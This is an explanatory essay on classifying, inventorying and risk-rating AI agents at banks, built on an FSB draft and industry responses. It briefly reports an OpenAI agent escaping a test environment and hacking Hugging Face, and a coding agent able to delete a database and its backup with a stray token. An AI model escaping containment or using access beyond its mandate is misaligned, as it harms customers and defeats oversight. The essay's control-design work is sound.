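These cases are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how common such failures are. In *Agentic Accountability*, Bahidika (2026) examined a larger set, 177 reports from the AI Incident Database. Of the 41 incidents that caused tangible harm, 26 involved systems that acted without a person authorising each action. The other 15 suggest that a person's approval doesn't guarantee safety.

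The classification below draws on these cases, the Financial Stability Board's June 2026 draft and some of the responses to it. No supervisor has issued this classification, and its thresholds are illustrative.

### What one entry describes

An inventory entry could describe a model, a use, an agent, or an agent together with its permissions. The choice matters because each entry gets only one rating.

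The traditional method of listing models fails quickly with agents. Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation* gives the example of a bank that uses the same language model to draft research summaries, recommend credit decisions to an underwriter, and make payments. A bad summary might waste an analyst's morning, while a bad payment could send millions of dollars to the wrong account. A single entry for the model would give both uses the same risk tier.

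The Financial Stability Board applies its recommended practices to "AI use cases", which would treat acting on customer records, sending messages and making decisions as separate uses. But a use case describes what the bank wants a system to do, and at PocketOS the intended use did not indicate the danger.

Some of the more advanced banks described in the FSB's draft "certify" an agent that several departments share. They review it once, approve it within set boundaries, and record its status and permitted scope in the inventory. Certification isn't enough by itself, because the damage an agent can do depends on what its login lets it access.

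Certavixx Technologies proposes an inventory entry for the whole "delegated decision-and-action system", including the model, its instructions, tools, permissions and data, and the points where people decide. JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation* makes a similar argument about access control, saying that a bank has to settle which actions an agent may take, under whose authority and in what circumstances, as well as who may log in.

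The most useful inventory entry covers one system, in one use, with one set of permissions. If a bank gives its refund agent's software to the card disputes team under a different login, it needs a second entry. Both entries should link to a shared record of the language model, so that staff can find every affected system when the supplier updates the model.

This unit works equally well for a program made of fixed rules. It also removes firms' incentive to avoid controls by calling an agent a "workflow tool", which Certavixx Technologies fears they might do.

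Systems that only advise people also belong in the inventory, because a manager can remove the approval step in an afternoon. Agents still in testing belong there too. CNA reports that in July an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The bank can cover agents that customers bring themselves by making an entry for each route into its records and filling in the same fields.

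### What each entry records

Nine fields cover most of what a bank needs to know. The table shows example entries for a refund agent with broader credentials than its job requires.

| Field | Example | Reason to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The head of customer refunds | Somebody has to answer for the agent and be able to withdraw it |
| Actions allowed | Pay fee refunds of up to $25 | Testers need a boundary to test |
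| Credentials | Its own login, which can pay refunds of any size | An error or attack can go as far as the login does |
| Data | All customers' accounts, and messages from the public | This shows what could leak and whether outsiders can plant instructions |
| Volume | 2,000 refunds a week, and at most 500 a day | The maximum determines how fast an error can spread |
| Reversibility | Staff can correct a payment within a day | Some errors need prevention because correction comes too late |
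| Review | Nobody approves payments, and staff check the log daily | The bank needs to know who would notice an error, and when |
| Supplier | An outside company provides the language model | The agent can change although the bank has changed nothing |
| Stop procedure | The duty manager revokes the login | Staff need to know what to do at 3 a.m. |

The owner should be a named person. JPMorgan Chase wants an identifiable human to own each system and its approved use. Checking the system is a separate job. The FSB's draft assigns monitoring to staff who did not help design the system. This is sensible because a manager who introduced an agent to save money has a reason to overlook its mistakes.

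Allowed actions and credentials need separate fields because the difference between them is often the most important fact in the entry. In the example, the agent is supposed to handle amounts only up to $25, but its login permits larger ones. The credentials field should also state whose authority the agent uses. JPMorgan Chase distinguishes agents with their own identity, agents that represent a particular person, and agents that act as privileged parts of a system. An agent that represents an employee may gain new permissions when that employee is promoted, without anyone deciding that the agent should have them.

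To assess reversibility, Bahidika suggests asking whether the action can be reversed automatically, for how long, and whether outsiders can see the action. The answers can differ between a record and its consequences. For example, a system may be able to restore a customer's old address but not recall a card already posted to the new one. The inventory entry should cover both, and give the date when someone last tried the reversal.

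The supplier field will sometimes have gaps. JPMorgan Chase points out that a bank's oversight of an agent it has bought can depend on what the vendor reveals. If the vendor won't say which model the agent uses or when that model is updated, the bank should write "unknown" and assume the agent can change at any time. The bank could also restrict the agent to low-risk work until it learns more.

A stop procedure is of little use until someone has tested it. *Stephen T independent response* asked the FSB to call for tested deactivation, because the FSB concedes in its own draft that overriding an agent's actions can be difficult or impossible. The test should include work the agent has left unfinished. If a duty manager revokes a refund agent's login after it has paid six customers but before it has recorded the payments, staff who take over the queue may pay all six again. The procedure therefore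 needs a step for comparing the queue with the payment system's records.

The FSB's draft lets firms keep fuller records for their riskier uses, so some entries can have less detail than this. For a tool that helps staff find the holiday policy, a bank could reasonably record only the owner, the credentials and the supplier.

### The rating rule

Bahidika, like Szpruch and colleagues, numbers tiers in the opposite direction to the OCC. Words avoid that confusion.

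| Tier | Worst harm from one action |
|---|---|
| Low | A nuisance that costs nobody money, privacy or a right |
| Moderate | A loss that is easy to absorb, such as $25 for a customer or $12,500 for a large bank |
| High | A loss of hundreds of dollars for a customer, exposure of private data, or loss of a legal right |
| Critical | Loss of someone's savings or home, or a bank that can't serve its customers |

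A bank can then rate each system in seven steps:

1. *Find the worst action.* List everything the system's credentials allow, including any other credentials it could find, and take the tier of the most harmful item. If the system only gives advice, assume that an employee follows the advice without reading it.

2. *Adjust for reach.* Multiply the most customers the system could affect in a day by 90 days, which is about how long Air Canada took to admit its chatbot's error. If the result is over 10,000 customers, raise the tier by one. A smaller bank would choose a lower number.

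3. *Adjust for reversibility.* If nobody can undo the effect, and it is more than a nuisance, the tier is at least high.

4. *Record the rating before controls.*

5. *Repeat the first three steps with controls in place.* Count only limits, delays and alarms that staff have tested, and replace the 90 days with the time the bank actually needs to notice an error. If a tested delay lets the bank undo everything before a customer suffers, lower the tier by one.

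6. *Credit human review if the records support it.* Lower the tier by one if a person approves every action and reviewers caught at least 90 of 100 planted errors in the past six months. The minimum from the third step still applies.

7. *Record the rating after controls* next to the first one.

The first step has to include combinations of actions. Bahidika uses the term "tier laundering" for several actions that each look harmless but add up to something serious. For example, an agent that pays 40 refunds of $25 into the same account has paid out $1,000 without exceeding its limit. The bank would also need a limit on refunds per account.

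Under the rule, high scores in accuracy tests do not lower a system's tier. The tier determines how strictly a bank tests the system, so lowering it for good results would reduce the testing that produced them. Error rates still matter when the bank decides whether to launch an agent.

#### What a reviewer has to show

Michigan's examiners are a good reason to ask for evidence that human review works before lowering a system's risk rating, though many firms would lower it as soon as they added a reviewer. The FSB's draft suggests investigating both rubber-stamping and cases where staff override so many recommendations that the agent seems misaligned with its task. JPMorgan Chase would review the same patterns. Approval records are ambiguous, so the rule relies on whether reviewers catch planted errors.

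The 90% threshold is a judgement. A reviewer who just meets it misses a tenth of the errors. A test with 100 planted errors gives a fairly reliable result, since a team that catches 90 of them very probably has a true catch rate above 80%. Even a good reviewer lowers the system's risk rating by only one tier, because an error that gets through does as much harm as it would have done without a reviewer.

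Having an employee watch an agent without approving its actions does not lower the rating in the sixth step, but it can lower the rating through the fifth step if it shortens the time to detection.

#### Two ratings for each system

The Financial Stability Board asks firms to assess both inherent risk, the risk before any controls, and residual risk, the risk that remains after them. Recording only residual risk would hide how much a system depends on its controls.

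Suppose two agents are both rated moderate after controls, but before controls one was rated moderate and the other critical. The second agent is safe only as long as its limits work. If an engineer switches off its payment limit during weekend maintenance, the duty manager can see immediately from its rating before controls how dangerous it has become. The bank should also test that limit more often than it tests anything about the first agent.

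Narrower credentials improve the first rating, while a limit elsewhere in the bank's software improves only the second. Where both are possible, narrower credentials are usually better because nobody has to remember to keep them switched on.

#### Two people, one rating

The steps leave room for judgement, especially about the worst action. Bahidika compared the tiers derived from three annotators' separate descriptions of the same incidents. Agreement was respectable but far from perfect, with kappa between 0.58 and 0.77 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two employees should therefore rate each system separately, and the higher tier should apply until they resolve any difference.

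### Why averages hide the worst factor

An autonomous payment agent can get the same rating as a research assistant if a bank scores every factor from 1 to 4 and takes the average, as the OCC's factors showed. The average also depends on how many harmless questions are on the form, though a bank might find this method simpler.

An agent that can delete a live database might score 4 for harm and 4 for irreversibility, but 1 for volume and 1 for data sensitivity, because it rarely runs and reads no customer files. Its average is 10/4, or 2.5, halfway between moderate and high. The bank then adds four questions, on documentation, staff training, the supplier's contract and the age of the software. The agent scores 1 on each, and its average falls to 14/8, or 1.75. It now rates below moderate, although it can still delete the database as easily as before.

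Giving irreversibility extra weight helps only a little. If it counts three times, the average over the longer form is 22/10, or 2.2, which is still close to moderate.

Using the highest score instead of the average would solve this problem, but it would class most tools built on language models as critical. A tool that summarises complaints for staff, for example, might score 4 because its language model is hard to explain, and so be classed as critical. The bank could then no longer tell which tools needed attention first.

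Setting a minimum tier for systems that take irreversible actions avoids both errors. The database agent stays in the high tier or above whatever its other scores, and the summary tool doesn't move up a tier just because its model is opaque.

Certavixx Technologies similarly argues in its response that good practice in one area can't make up for certain failings in another. Its examples are unrestricted access to customers' money, unlimited use of tools, the lack of a tamper-proof log, and an emergency stop that nobody has tested. The first two would raise a system's tier under the rule above. A missing log or an untested stop is better treated as a reason not to launch the system, because a bank can fix either one without changing what the system can do.

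### Six worked entries

The systems and figures in the table are invented. Each bank would have to substitute its own.

| System | Worst action its permissions or advice could lead to | Before controls | Tested controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant, which summarises complaints about fees of up to $50 | Staff wrongly reject a complaint | Moderate | Staff decide each complaint, and caught 96 of 100 planted errors | Low |
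| Credit scorecard | The bank makes loans that people can't repay | Critical | Underwriters decide each case, and caught 93 of 100 planted errors | High |
| Capped refund agent | Strangers receive customers' records | Critical | Access to one customer at a time, $25 a refund, 500 refunds a day, a daily log check | Moderate |
| Address-change agent | A card or statement goes to a stranger | High | Nothing goes to a new address until the customer confirms it in the app | Moderate |
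| Collections email agent | People learn of someone else's debt, or pay money they don't owe | Critical | Fixed wording, a check against the record, 2,000 emails a day, a daily sample | High |
| Agent that releases fraud holds | A customer's savings go to a criminal | Critical | A person approves each release, but caught only 61 of 100 planted errors | Critical |

The *drafting assistant* can't reject a complaint itself, so the first rating assumes that employees do whatever its summary implies. A wrongly rejected complaint costs the customer up to $50, and the bank can still pay later. At 40 complaints a day, the assistant could affect 3,600 people in 90 days, which is too few to raise its tier above moderate. Its reviewers' record then reduces the tier to low. If the bank let the assistant close complaints without review, that reduction would no longer apply and the tier would return to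 moderate.

The *scorecard* starts in the high tier because a loan that someone can't repay costs far more than a few hundred dollars. At 200 applications a day, it reaches 18,000 people in 90 days, which raises it to critical. Review by underwriters lowers it back to high. If a bank connected the scorecard to an automatic accept-or-reject rule, it would have to return it to the critical tier, even with the formula unchanged.

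The *refund agent*'s risk falls the most. Its credentials let it open every account, so an attacker's message could expose private data on a large scale. Once software confines it to the logged-in customer's account and the payment system enforces the limits, the worst it can do in a day is pay out $12,500 wrongly or refuse valid refunds, and the bank can correct both errors. A moderate rating is one tier more lenient than an OCC examiner might choose, because the OCC's moderate tier requires a person's approval. The bank should therefore be ready to show its tests of those limits.

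Bahidika would go further than the OCC and have a person approve refunds by default. That seems excessive for small refunds, because another example in the same paper describes a wrongly paid one as modest in harm and reversible.

The *address-change agent* handles 100 requests a day, or 9,000 in 90 days, which is just under the threshold for reach. It still starts in the high tier because a statement delivered to a stranger permanently exposes private data. Texting the customer about the change would not lower the tier, since people ignore such messages. Holding all post until the customer confirms the address does lower it, because an error then does no harm while the bank waits.

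This entry also shows why the FSB's draft separates risk from materiality, meaning how much a use matters to the firm's viability, critical operations and legal duties. A bank could manage for a week without its address-change agent, so the agent isn't very material, but it can do serious harm. The scorecard is both material and risky. If the bank records both ratings, it can use materiality to decide which systems need a fallback and risk to decide which ones need limits.

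Before controls, the *collections agent* can send 5,000 emails a day. Fixed wording prevents invented threats and deadlines, and checking each email against the customer's record prevents it from stating the wrong amount. But if the record contains an old email address, the customer's former partner may learn about the debt. That disclosure can't be undone, so the agent's risk rating can't go below high. Having a team leader approve the day's 2,000 emails with one click does not count towards lowering the rating.

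Human review does not improve the risk rating of the *agent that releases fraud holds*, because reviewers missed 39 of 100 planted errors. They may miss errors because they see only the agent's reasons for releasing a payment. Better training might help them catch 90 of 100, which would improve the rating to high. It would be quicker to let the agent release only payments below $200 and have experienced staff decide the rest without seeing its recommendation. The rating would then also be high, because $200 sent to a criminal usually cannot be recovered, but no customer could lose their savings through the agent.

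### When to rate a system again

A rating describes a system on the day someone rated it. Eight kinds of change should lead to a new one.

| Change | What to look at first |
|---|---|
| The system gets a new tool or permission, or someone leaves a password where it can read it | The worst action |
| Somebody removes a limit, delay or alarm, or it fails a test | The rating after controls |
| The supplier or the bank changes the model or its instructions | Whether earlier tests still hold |
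| A system for staff opens to the public, or serves a new group of customers | Reach, and text from outsiders |
| Volume rises sharply | Reach |
| The bank drops an approval step, or reviewers catch fewer than 90% of planted errors | The credit for review |
| Another system gains the power to change records that this one relies on | Combinations of actions |
| An incident or near miss occurs, at the bank or at another customer of the same supplier | Every step |

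A system's rating can go down when a firm reassesses it. The Financial Stability Board expects some risks to decline as firms understand a technology better. It also wants firms to reassess a use when they extend it to critical operations, since many first use agents for unimportant work and expand from there.

Certavixx Technologies argues that reviews on fixed dates are too slow when a model changes overnight and wasteful when a system hasn't changed. It is right about the speed. If a bank rates its systems every January and an engineer gives one of them a new permission in February, the rating is wrong for 11 months. A bank can prevent this by setting its access software to block the new permission until the system's owner updates its inventory entry.

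Scheduled reviews are still useful, because a system's access can change without anyone requesting a permission, as it did with the stray token at PocketOS. If a bank searched for stored credentials every week, such a token would make a rating wrong for at most seven days.

When the bank retires an agent, it should keep the inventory entry open until somebody has revoked all the agent's credentials. An agent that nobody uses may still have a working login, and an attacker could use that login without anyone noticing a change in the agent's work.

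### Are there too many agents to list?

In a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 52% of respondents in the financial sector reported active adoption of AI agents, including 29% that were running pilots, according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026). If every employee can build an agent in a few minutes, an inventory of them could be out of date before it is finished.

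The objection that an inventory takes too much work is a good one if every agent has a separate entry, but it is much weaker if agents with the same use and permissions share one. Suppose a bank has 4,000 agents. Of these, 3,700 only search internal documents for staff, and they have five sets of permissions. The other 300 can act, and they have 55 sets. If the agents in each group do the same job, the bank needs 60 entries. At two hours each, rating them takes 120 hours, compared with 8,000 hours for rating every agent separately.

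When several agents share an inventory entry, one of them may have acquired credentials that the entry doesn't list. Software can check for this every night by comparing each agent's actual credentials with the entry. The entry should record the group's total reach, because an update to the model the agents share could make all of them fail together.

The bank can keep the inventory current by refusing to issue credentials to any system without an entry, so that owners have to register their systems. This approach misses what the FSB calls "shadow AI", tools that employees adopt without authorisation, because employees can let an agent use their logins. JPMorgan Chase wants records that distinguish an agent's actions from a person's, which would help to expose such agents. Some will remain hidden, and a bank that suspects it has many should reduce what ordinary staff logins can do.

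According to the FSB's draft, some large international banks keep their AI inventories in dedicated software that tracks approvals and the links between models, while banks with fewer AI systems use spreadsheets.

### Do existing registers already cover this?

Banks already keep registers of who has access to which systems and of operational risks such as fraud and technology failures. Some bankers might reasonably ask what a separate inventory of AI systems that act would add.

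JPMorgan Chase reports that adapting existing frameworks has worked best for it, and the FSB's draft allows firms to build on their model inventories and their registers of systems and suppliers. Both are good arguments against a separate database that employees fill in by hand. Information that people copy from one register to another soon goes out of date.

However, the existing registers may not show a risk that spans more than one of them. At a bank with PocketOS's problem, the access register might list a token for managing web domains, and the operational risk register might list the loss of a customer database, with a backup as the control. Both entries could be accurate without showing that a coding agent could use the token to delete both the database and the backup. Certavixx Technologies describes the same problem in how organisations divide responsibility. The teams for models,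 security, data and suppliers each see one component, and nobody is accountable for what the whole system is authorised to do.

The bank can close most of this gap with a shared identifier. If the refund agent has the same number in every register, its inventory entry can take the agent's credentials from the access register, past errors from the operational risk register, and contract from the list of suppliers. The owner then has to add only what no existing register contains, chiefly the worst action, the two ratings and the results of the planted-error tests.

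A bank can check in an afternoon whether its existing registers are good enough. It could pick ten acting systems at random and ask someone outside the teams that run them to find, using only the registers, the worst thing each system could do, who could stop it, and when anyone last tried to stop it. If that person can answer for all ten, the bank doesn't need a new inventory.
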